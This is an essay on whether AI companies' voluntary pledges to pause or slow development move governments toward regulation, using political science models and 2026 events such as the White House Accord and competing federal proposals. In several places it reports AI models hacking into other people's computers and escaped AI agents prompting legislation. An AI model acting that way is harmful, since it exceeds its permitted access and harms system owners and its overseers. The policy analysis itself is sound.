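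A warning is more persuasive when it comes from someone with a reason not to give it. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) that a rational decision-maker can sometimes benefit from seeking biased advice. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the argument to foreign policy. An adviser who nearly always favours going ahead gives little information by recommending it again. But if that adviser recommends stopping, the problem is probably bad enough to overcome the bias, so the recommendation reveals more than a neutral adviser's objection would.

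AI companies make money by building AI, so a demand for strict limits should be more persuasive coming from one of them than from a campaign group. But their biases differ, and a company's reputation for caution can weaken its warnings. Anthropic has warned about AI for years, so few people are surprised when it does so again. The same warning from a company that had fought regulation would be more informative. If legislators think a leading company wants regulation to burden smaller rivals, they will also expect it to call for rules and be less persuaded when it does.

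*When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) models this problem for governments. Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, opened relations with communist China, and the Israeli hawk Menachem Begin gave up the Sinai in return for peace with Egypt. In the model, politicians know more than voters about whether a policy will work, but voters are also unsure what the politicians want. A surprising proposal might therefore reflect new facts or a change in what the party wants. When a left-wing government proposes a right-wing policy, voters have less reason to attribute it to ideology, so credibility depends on both the policy and who proposes it.

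In a simplified version of the model, AI rules range from 0 (none) to 10 (a complete ban). One company usually favours rules at level 2 and another favours level 6, and both now call for level 8. If observers attribute half of any surprising change to new information about danger and half to company politics, they will conclude that the first company's new information justifies 3 points of extra strictness and the second's only 1. The full model also accounts for politicians' wish to win elections. One of its main results is that moderate right-wing policies are more likely to come from right-wing parties, but extreme right-wing policies are more likely to come from left-wing parties.

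According to Cukierman and Tommasi's 1995 draft, such reversals are more likely when the policy change is large and rare, needs public approval, and has results so far in the future that voters have to judge it by who proposes it. A law to halt AI development would meet all of these conditions. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because a government in the model has to carry out its proposal if it wins. A company that asks for a law does not decide whether it passes, and may privately expect it to fail.

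Company politics also made the signals of 2026 harder to interpret. After the employees' letter in July, outsiders could reasonably attribute a company's new caution to pressure from its staff. But the staff work with the models, so they may have been responding to danger.

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the saying that "only Nixon could go to China" in survey experiments. In one of them, described in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban*, participants read about a hawkish or dovish president who either withdrew troops as a gesture towards China or kept the status quo. Withdrawing troops raised disapproval by 35.4 percentage points for the dove and by 12 for the hawk.

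The hawk had a large advantage but still lost approval by making peace. By analogy, a politician known for supporting the AI industry might lose less approval by proposing a compulsory halt than a long-standing critic would, but could still lose some. The experiment is weaker evidence about companies, because participants were judging a president who had acted, not a firm asking a government to act.

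### Political cover

An official may already believe that AI is dangerous but keep quiet for fear of looking ignorant or hostile to business. That official can cite a company's pledge to pause, and opponents will find it harder to call a pause absurd. The pledge could have this effect even if it changes nobody's mind about the danger.

Experiments on public opinion give only modest support to the idea that endorsements help. Political scientists call an endorsement from a prominent person or organisation an elite cue when people use it to form their own opinions. For *Can interest groups shape public opinion?*, Hartmann, Stuckatz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 9,000 people, half in Germany and half in Britain. Respondents read about a carbon tax or a subsidy for electric cars. Some saw no endorsement, while others learned that Greenpeace supported the policy, either alone or with a coalition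 of business, trade union and civic groups. In some versions, Greenpeace also organised a protest. The message came as text, a flyer or a video. The researchers then asked how respondents would vote in a referendum and whether they wanted to send a letter to the minister.

All the messages raised support for the car subsidy by similar amounts, whether they named a coalition that included business, Greenpeace alone, or no supporter. The video raised stated support for the carbon tax, but endorsements did not. An endorsement from Greenpeace alone made people more willing to send a supportive letter about the tax, while the coalition's had no clear effect.

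The endorsements of the subsidy did raise respondents' estimates of public support, by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points. This matters because politicians take less of a risk when they back a policy they think the public supports. Hartmann and colleagues also note that in observational studies, broad coalitions are associated with more success in getting policies adopted, even though they do little to persuade the public. This may be because officials pay more attention than voters to who supports a proposal, or because coalitions form around proposals that were going to succeed anyway.

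A compulsory AI halt probably resembles the carbon tax more than the subsidy, because people would have to give something up. But the costs would be less visible than those of a tax, and people who feared for their own safety or jobs might see a halt as a benefit. In their review of earlier experiments, Hartmann and colleagues found that successful campaigns tended to stress immediate personal risks or benefits. Their own experiment did not test the most relevant case, a company endorsing limits on itself. Every endorsement included Greenpeace, which people already expect to support climate policy.

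### Showing that a halt is possible

Companies often resist regulation by arguing that nobody could comply with it. A company that voluntarily does what a rule would require weakens this argument. OpenAI's halts in the summer of 2026 showed that a frontier developer can stop some of its training for weeks and stay in business. A legislator who wants a power to order such halts can now cite these as an example.

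A two-week halt in one kind of training does not show that a company could survive a year without any training, or that inspectors could tell whether laboratories in several countries had all stopped. Nor does a promise show that a halt is possible, since nobody has yet tried to carry it out. Legislators may even conclude from a reciprocal pledge that a halt is impractical for now, if the company says it would stop once verification exists but that verification does not yet exist. They may also conclude that they should fund research into verification, which would be a useful but smaller result.

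### A new middle

Lawmakers often look for a compromise between competing positions, so a pledge might change the outcome by changing those positions. Suppose that, on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, the industry wants rules at 0, campaigners want 10, and lawmakers choose the midpoint, 5. If the whole industry moves to 4 and the campaigners stay at 10, the midpoint rises to 7. But if only one company moves to 4, and lawmakers start to treat it as the cautious side and ignore the campaigners, they might settle on 2, midway between that company and the rest of the industry.

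*Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* describes the second possibility as a deliberate strategy of creating a new moderate position to make an existing one look radical. A conditional pause could have this effect without anyone intending it. By calling for pacing in September and then rejecting a pause in November, Amodei made slower development more respectable, but may also have made the campaigners' demand for a full stop look more extreme.

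Researchers have studied the more familiar possibility, that a radical group makes moderates look reasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about one activist group, then read a description of a moderate group that was the same for everyone. The researchers varied whether the first group had moderate or radical aims and whether it used peaceful or radical methods. In the climate experiment, the radical methods included damaging the property of fossil fuel companies and throwing stones at employees' cars.

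Support for the moderate climate group averaged 69.3 out of 100 when the other group was peaceful and 73.2 when it used radical methods. The animal rights experiment found a similar effect, about a seventh of a standard deviation. When the other group used radical methods, participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. The other group's aims had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public takes actions more seriously than carefully worded statements of aims.

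In the experiments, radical methods made the moderate group more popular, but that is different from making the public want stricter laws. The methods did not change participants' answers to broader questions about animal rights, and the climate experiment found no sign that they reduced support for climate policy. Participants also read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably made the contrast stronger than it would be in ordinary life.

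Other experiments are less encouraging for radicals. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from 485 participants in Britain and 455 in the United States, who read about protests over university catering and fracking. Stanford's business school describes experiments by Willer in which extreme protests reduced support for the protesters' own movement. For example, conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists after reading that the activists had blocked the entrance to a clinic.

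It is unclear who the radicals are in the case of AI. Campaigners who want a complete stop have mostly marched peacefully, and the experiments found that radical aims alone did not benefit moderates. A company that stopped all training by itself would be taking drastic action, which might make a law requiring only conditional halts look mild. But a company giving up its own income is very different from activists throwing stones, and no one in these experiments read about a business. The experiments are better evidence that comparisons affect judgement than that an AI company's pledge would move policy in a particular direction.

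### An imagined Anthropic pause

In spring 2026, a member of an online forum published a fictional news report in which Anthropic stops training new models. The company keeps selling its existing products but gives no date for resuming training. Its only official explanation is that its safety techniques are inadequate for models at their current level. Within two days, AI-related shares lose more than $800 billion, and a bill to stop data centre construction gains eight new sponsors in Congress. Five governments call for emergency negotiations, and China expresses concern. A sceptic in the story suspects regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit, but others answer that no publicity stunt would cost so much.

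The story was written to challenge the belief that a company that paused alone would accomplish nothing. In the story, Anthropic's pause is a costly signal, because the size of its losses persuades people that its fears are real. The pause also gives political cover to legislators who had seemed extreme, since they can now point to the company.

Critics on the forum replied that an unexplained halt would confuse governments more than it moved them. They compared it to OpenAI's board firing Sam Altman in 2023. The board said he had not been consistently candid but gave no convincing evidence, and he was soon back in charge. The author conceded that the governments' reactions came too quickly and that so many were unlikely to happen together, but still expected a pause to have large effects.

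The critics were right that a costly halt may convince a legislator that something is wrong without showing what it is. If the company fears that its models will deceive their operators, the legislator might want limits on training. If it fears that hackers will steal them, better security might be enough. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* argues more generally that costly signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences. Real halts can be less clear than the fictional one. Anthropic's delay in November gave legislators neither a specific danger to respond to nor an obvious loss to convince them.

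One critic described a halt that might work better. Anthropic would first try every repair it could think of, then ask outside evaluators and a government institute to examine the evidence that the repairs had failed. It would show the results to rival companies, some of which might have noticed similar problems. Amodei would then testify before Congress with a draft law ready. These steps would reduce suspicion that the halt had a commercial motive and give officials a specific proposal to support.

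Publishing detailed evidence of a dangerous ability could help someone else reproduce it. Outside evaluators could instead examine the details privately and confirm in public that the danger was real. Legislators would then have to trust the evaluators, which is easier if the company did not choose them.

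## What governments did after AI companies called for slower development

The heads of the four largest AI companies all endorsed slower development on 12 September 2026, which allows a comparison of the policies governments were considering before and after that day. If company statements widen the range of policies that politicians can support, officials should have moved towards limits on the pace of AI, and earlier events should not be enough to explain the move. Nobody promised to stop anything that day, so the comparison tests statements more than pledges, and a weak response would not show that a firmer promise would also have failed.

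### Congress and the White House before 12 September

At the start of September, the party that controlled Congress was not planning to work on AI. *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work* (Wu, 2026) reported on 2 September that House Republicans wanted more time in Washington for unfinished business such as the annual defence bill.

Several AI bills were already pending. Solender (2026), in *Scoop*, describes two with sponsors from both parties. The AI Kill Switch Act would require AI systems to keep a way for humans to slow them or shut them down, which would make a halt easier to carry out but would not order one. The FRONTIER Act would create national rules for developing and deploying new models, and whether it slowed developers down would depend on those rules.

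Senator Bernie Sanders had gone much further with his Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) says he introduced it on 3 September, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says he unveiled it with Representative Greg Casar on 23 September. His push for a forced pause began before the chief executives' statements, since Berkowitz cited it the morning after them. The bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity. It would also stop advanced AI development until a new federal department had safety rules and a review process in place. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and a company could face legal action to dissolve it.

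Sanders's office used the companies' own conditional pledges to argue for the bill. It pointed out that major developers had said they would halt if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and complained that none had "taken meaningful steps to back up these words". This is the clearest case of a legislator citing such pledges in support of a compulsory pause. A pledge may therefore help to widen policy by disappointing people who expected the companies to keep it.

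By 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, four House Democrats were circulating a letter asking the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to recall the House at once and keep it in session until Congress advanced AI safeguards. Solender reports that members of both parties had proposed something similar that week, after current and former Anthropic researchers warned that AI could kill off humanity within a decade. The four Democrats also wrote that "AI experts and leading companies agree" that safeguards and American leadership are compatible. Legislators were therefore already using the companies' support to defend their call for safeguards before the companies' heads called for a slower pace.

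In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a law requiring developers to test their models, publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators. The phrase in Amodei's title had already appeared in the employees' July letter, which asked governments to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, quotes that request and discusses whether domestic regulation should come before an international agreement.

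The administration preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June had created a process that let developers choose to show the government their models before release. That month, Anthropic called for a way for companies to slow down together. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026) quotes a scornful response from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser: "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you." It also quotes Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, who thought the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed a short time earlier. Hall's remark suggests that views of what is politically possible had begun to shift by June, at least among people who study politics.

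### Trump's refusal and the House recess

Trump rejected a slowdown within a day. Asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or be regulated, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He said "we can put guardrails" but did not describe any. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one.

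According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the whole thing a hoax. He concluded that a warning that went against the companies' interests could not be sincere, although in theory such a warning should be more persuasive than one that serves them. Sacks suspected the companies of seeking regulatory capture, and as another possible motive he pointed out that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

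Sacks advised companies that wanted to slow down to do so without anyone's permission. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote in a post quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), adding that he would support a decision to slow down if the unreleased models were that frightening. This was friendlier than his reply in June, but it still called for no government action.

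Johnson took a similar position. He accepted the need for "some guardrails" but opposed a moratorium because of China. Shutt's *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability* reports that Johnson said Congress could not yet write a law because "nobody in the room knows yet what that should look like", and that lawmakers were not inside the frontier laboratories. He used the chief executives' call for slower development as a reason for Congress not to require it, saying that the companies should regulate themselves and that "if they want to slow it down, they should".

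*Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that 107 Democrats, by contrast, had asked Johnson by 17 September to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. The number of names had risen from four in six days. The chief executives' statements may have encouraged some members to sign, but the first letter was still collecting signatures when Amodei published his essay, so it would have grown anyway. The House left a day early for a seven-week campaign break without acting.

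When Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September, the Los Angeles Times noted that possible 2028 presidential candidates had also been rushing out AI plans. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, had released one the day before. Several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the ban, but the bill was still unlikely to pass the Republican Congress.

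### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the accord is about machines that surpass humans. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out its four layers of control:

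- Each company monitors the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, including their potential for cyber, biological and chemical attacks.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

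None of this limits the pace of development, since a company could do all four while training its next model as fast as its chips allowed. A company has to fix any fault an auditor finds, but the accord does not require it to stop work in the meantime. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) adds that the text contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and asked for "tremendous self-regulation". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

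Even so, Trump's position had shifted a little. Two weeks after writing that the country needed only a strong president, he signed an accord that provides for outside auditors and includes the concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". One clause gives some idea of why he shifted. It commits companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects it with the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. Those break-ins probably influenced the clause more than any call for restraint did.

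The external evaluator is more likely to reflect the companies' influence. Amodei had committed Anthropic on 12 September to admitting evaluators, Altman had followed, and Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. The resemblance is loose because an auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator with a badge and a company laptop. The accord also adopted the part of Amodei's plan that slows development least. In the same essay, he had asked for limits on the rate of progress, which the accord does not include.

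The administration later added deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check deadlines more easily than statements of principle, but these deadlines concern oversight, not the speed of development. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the standards are due.

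### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model, he outlined five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The first three would legally require much of what Anthropic had proposed in June or the companies had voluntarily promised in September.

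Amodei's plan would also let public agencies or licensed private testers examine models and block their training or deployment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. This resembles a company's pledge to pause if its models prove dangerous, but with someone outside the company to judge the danger and a legal penalty, which such pledges usually lack.

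The speed limit would require a company that had trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a successor. A 60-day wait would limit a chain of models, each helping to build the next, to about six new models a year. A 90-day wait would allow four, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself would allow 26. The rule would slow developers fairly little while a new frontier model takes many months to build, and much more if AI cut that time to weeks. It would not stop engineers or older models from working on the successor during the wait. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* had in August quoted a description of pacing as not attaching a rocket engine to a car, which is quite close to what the waiting period would do.

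A lot depends on who decides that a model is "much more capable" and who can extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend it. The article also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objected that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on making the regulators trustworthy. Mowshowitz worried instead that the rules would be too weak. He doubted that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. Amodei did want the law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

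OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. The proposal would limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) quotes the company as saying it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. The first threshold would concern whether developers can still reliably monitor what their models do.

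A cap on capability appears stricter than a speed limit, because a company that reached the cap would have to stop there until the conditions for raising it were met. But OpenAI did not say where the first cap should be. According to Diario TI, it also gave governments no specific role and did not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI prefers to measure capability by perplexity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

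In September Altman had been more supportive of legislation. He wrote that OpenAI would "welcome a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", according to ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026), though he added that the company need not wait for one. The November post does not withdraw that support, but a legislator who wanted to turn the post into a bill would have to invent the regulator, the test and the penalty, whereas Amodei's outline sketches all three.

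On 5 December the two essays were five days old, so it was too early to judge whether legislators would adopt their proposals. Bills already in Congress overlap with both. The FRONTIER Act covers development as well as release, and Sanders's bill would ban what OpenAI wants to limit. A new bill with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be good evidence of Amodei's influence, because the range is so specific.

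Any such bill would go to a different Congress, because Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January. The publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. A law can become more likely because its supporters replaced its opponents, without any politician changing position, so this is not in itself a shift in the Overton window. Transformer also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and that groups favouring safety did well. That is closer to evidence about the window, because it suggests that candidates could support strict rules without being punished for it. However, AI does not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

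### China and Britain

Amodei's September essay ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The easiest would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still, and a full pause the hardest.

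The first reaction in the Chinese press was hostile. The Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the ruling party, described the call for a slowdown as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage quoted by Alberto in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Trump had refused to slow down because China might overtake the United States, while the Global Times portrayed slowing down as an American plan to stay ahead. The article isn't government policy, and the two governments did make one small agreement. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes steps by the White House, announced around Xi Jinping's state visit in September, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may help in an emergency, but it doesn't limit what either country builds, and it falls short of even the easiest agreement on Amodei's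 list.

On 30 November, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Amodei's waiting period is meant to address this danger, but the compact's four subjects do not include a limit on the speed of AI development.

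Burnham spoke on the same day that Amodei and OpenAI published their proposals, so those proposals are very unlikely to have prompted the compact, though the September statements might have. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September. The British government was willing to speak more strongly about controlling AI, but it put off the bill that would have bound companies in Britain.

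### The public had already turned cautious

Americans wanted slower AI development long before the leaders of AI companies did. In a May 2025 poll reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% said businesses should get AI right even if progress was slower. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advances meant to keep ahead of countries like China.

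After 12 September, majorities still favoured caution. A CBS News survey conducted from 16 to 18 September, published as *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. In October the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 27% thought the speed was about right.

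The difference between 80% and 64% doesn't show that support for caution fell, because the two polls used different questions. Fox asked voters to choose between care and speed, while the October question was whether the present speed was wrong. Someone can favour care in general and be content with the present speed. No question in these polls was put to people both before and after 12 September, so the polls can't show whether the chief executives changed anyone's mind.

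One survey repeated a question, but both rounds were too early to show any change after September. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported in July on a Bentley University and Gallup survey in which nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year before. Public opinion of AI was therefore already getting worse well before September.

The polls also suggest what people were worried about. In an October survey for ABC News and the Washington Post, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% a high risk of many lost jobs, but only 33% a high risk of human extinction. Amodei's essay had warned of large-scale disaster, but people were more worried about harms that had already begun.

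### What else could have moved governments

Four other causes were at work in the same months, and each left different traces.

Officials wrote most often about the July hacking of Hugging Face and the similar incidents that followed. Sanders's office cited the incidents to justify his bill. Ten House members from both parties cited escaped AI agents in September when they asked their leaders to speed up AI legislation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The White House Accord includes a clause about models that hack. Officials seldom mentioned the chief executives' promises when they explained why they were acting, though officials can cite an incident for show.

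Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic fits the timing in Congress better than the hacking does. On 2 September, more than a month after OpenAI disclosed the hack, House Republicans had nothing planned on AI. By 11 September, days after Coxon and other Anthropic researchers had spoken out, members of both parties wanted the House back in session. Coxon's warning was also a stronger signal than Amodei's 12 September essay, because Coxon gave up his job and Amodei gave up very little. Coxon's time at an AI company complicates the comparison, since his warning may have carried weight because he, like Amodei, had seen the technology from the inside. But it was not a company statement, and it came with no promise to pause.

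Data centres explain a different part of the change. Their demand for land, water and electricity had made AI unpopular in many towns, and the only AI-related vote that Johnson had planned for September was on a bill to keep data centres from raising household energy costs. Anger about electricity bills gives politicians a reason to confront AI companies, but not an obvious reason to require outside auditors or a wait between models.

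The approaching election influenced much of the political response. Berkowitz noted that the chief executives spoke 51 days before the midterms, when legislators had suddenly seen that there were "points to be won by cracking down". The week before, Barack Obama had been advising Democrats to campaign on AI. An election can make politicians speak more forcefully about an issue without changing how they would vote on it, and the House held no vote in September that would have shown whether their positions had changed.

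The election also raises the possibility that politicians influenced the companies. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid "a crackdown that's not on its terms". If he is right, pressure in Congress helped to produce the statements of 12 September, and the harsher mood that followed them had partly existed beforehand.

Sanders's ban, the first recess letter, the language of pacing and the public's growing dislike of AI all came before the companies' September statements, so the statements could not have been their origin. The statements' influence is clearest in the idea of an outside evaluator, which appeared in Amodei's essay and, 17 days later, in an accord signed by the president. But Anthropic had been asking for a law on independent evaluation since June, and Trump took up the idea only after several companies' models had broken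 into other people's computers.

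## Whether voluntary restraint leads to law or replaces it

The White House Accord relies on AI companies to police themselves. It could become the basis for a law, or the reason Congress never passes one. Promoters of the early pledges to pause in case of danger hoped that laws would follow. Economists who study other industries have described how voluntary restraint can be used to keep a law from passing.

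### Pledges as drafts of laws

Karnofsky wanted regulators to be able to enforce if-then commitments eventually. If companies tried them first, everyone would learn which tests and safeguards worked in practice, and agreement might form around a framework for regulation. He also thought such commitments were a good compromise between people who expect AI to coach amateurs in making weapons by next year and people who think this will never happen. The first group can support the commitments because they expect them to force companies to build safeguards soon, and the second because they expect them to require little of companies beyond testing.

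Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that company policies would make effective regulation more likely, for several reasons. Officials can learn from the policies what companies already do, and a law can then require it of everyone. Companies get practice in the procedures a law would need, and it becomes more respectable to believe that safe development may require serious precautions. Christiano did not think the policies could replace a law, because some companies would not adopt them and nobody would supervise the rest properly. He wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder.

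Christiano based this confidence partly on conversations with people who knew more about policy. Also, in most of the discussions of voluntary policies he had seen, the likely alternative was to do even less. One reader objected that the public would take the term "responsible scaling policy" as an assurance that it was safe to keep going. Christiano also worried that the name could create a false sense of security.

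After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, a critic told Karnofsky in an online discussion that the plan had failed. The critic saw no movement towards if-then commitments in state or federal law, and thought nobody had worked out how to tie a legal duty to a test of a model's capabilities. The proposals that had gained support acted on companies directly, such as a failed California bill on liability for harm and the bills to stop data centre construction. The critic also thought people had spent years on company policies when they could have been explaining the risk of extinction to legislators.

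Karnofsky agreed that political support had fallen well short of his hopes, but replied that campaigns for an immediate pause had achieved even less. He thought that California's law SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice contained significant elements of the companies' policies. The general practice of testing for dangers and adding safeguards to match had also spread.

Whether voluntary pledges lead to law depends largely on which part of a pledge a law has to copy. The laws Karnofsky cited copy the companies' practice of writing and publishing a safety policy. He did not name one that orders a company to stop when its model reaches a given capability, the requirement that would turn a conditional pause into law.

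The law that Amodei outlined in November 2026 would include that part. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wants a government agency to set the thresholds. He proposed the law nine months after Anthropic gave up its own promise to pause. A pledge can apparently still serve as a draft for a law after the company withdraws it, though so far this one has led only to another proposal.

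### Restraining themselves just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models an industry that expects the public to campaign for a law. The companies first choose how far to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to campaign, which takes time and money. If it does, the government sets a standard after hearing from both sides. Since the companies can foresee this, they may restrain themselves just enough that a law would add too little to be worth the campaign.

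In a hypothetical example, each unit of strictness is worth $10 million to the public and costs the companies $6 million. A campaign would cost the public $30 million and win a law with 8 units. If the companies do nothing, the public campaigns, because it gets $80 million of protection for $30 million. If the companies voluntarily adopt 4 units, the law would add another 4, worth $40 million, so the campaign is still worthwhile. But if they adopt 5 units, the law would add only $30 million of protection, which is no more than the campaign costs, so the public doesn't campaign. The companies then spend $30 million on restraint instead of the $48 million the law would have cost them, and they also save whatever they would have spent on opposing the law.

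The public is no worse off than it would have been after a successful campaign. It has $50 million of protection and has spent nothing, and a campaign would also have left it $50 million ahead. To prevent a campaign, companies have to offer the public at least as much as it would have gained from one. The public does better still if the companies aren't sure how much a campaign would cost. They might then volunteer 6 units to be safe, which would leave the public with $60 million.

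In this model, companies restrain themselves only because they fear a law. If a campaign cost the public more than $80 million, nobody would campaign and the companies would volunteer nothing. If it cost $10 million, the companies would have to volunteer 7 units. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this in data on toxic chemicals. They treated growing membership of conservation groups as a sign of a growing threat of regulation, and found that companies responded by releasing less. On this view, campaigning for an AI law can lead companies to show some restraint even if the law never passes.

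The good result for the public assumes that companies keep their word. If there is only a 50% chance that they will keep a pledge of 5 units, the pledge is worth $25 million. People who know this should campaign, because the law would add $55 million of protection. People who fully trust the pledge will not campaign, and on average will be $25 million worse off than if they had. They can still campaign if the companies break the pledge, but they will have lost time. If AI is as dangerous as some of the companies say, the lost time could matter more than anything else in the calculation.

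Egorov and Harstad (2017) study this delay in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*. Their model adds activists who can boycott a company. Without a regulator, the company restrains itself to end or avoid a boycott. With an active regulator, it restrains itself to avoid public rules, and the activists boycott it to make those rules more likely. The possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs in their model but also causes delays. A delay of a few years is much less tolerable for a rule about AI models, which can change a great deal in six months, than for a rule about packaging.

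### What happened when people read about voluntary programmes

The model assumes that people weigh the cost of a campaign against what it would gain them. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how people respond through experiments on voters, environmental activists reached through the conservation group Audubon, and government officials. Learning about relatively modest voluntary programmes in which companies limited their own environmental harm made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect on activists is striking because they might have been expected to be more sceptical of such programmes, and the effect on officials is striking because they can influence regulation.

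Voluntary action reduced demand for a law most when every company in the industry took part. Malhotra and colleagues had reported in an earlier draft that the effect appeared only when nearly all companies did. A pledge by one AI company is therefore unlikely to reduce demand for a law by much, but a modest agreement among all the leading developers might.

Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, found a similar effect for laws on how companies treat people and the environment in other countries. They used a national referendum on the subject in Switzerland. Citizens there had a real decision to make, which somewhat reduces the concern that people answer survey questions about imaginary policies carelessly.

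None of these experiments involved a company that stopped work because it feared its own product. People who read that a factory has cut its pollution have less to worry about, but those who read that an AI company has halted training because a model might be dangerous may worry more and want a law more than before. It's not obvious whether reassurance or alarm would be the larger effect. Reassurance is probably stronger when a company announces a new safety procedure and carries on, and alarm when it halts work.

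### Raising rivals' costs

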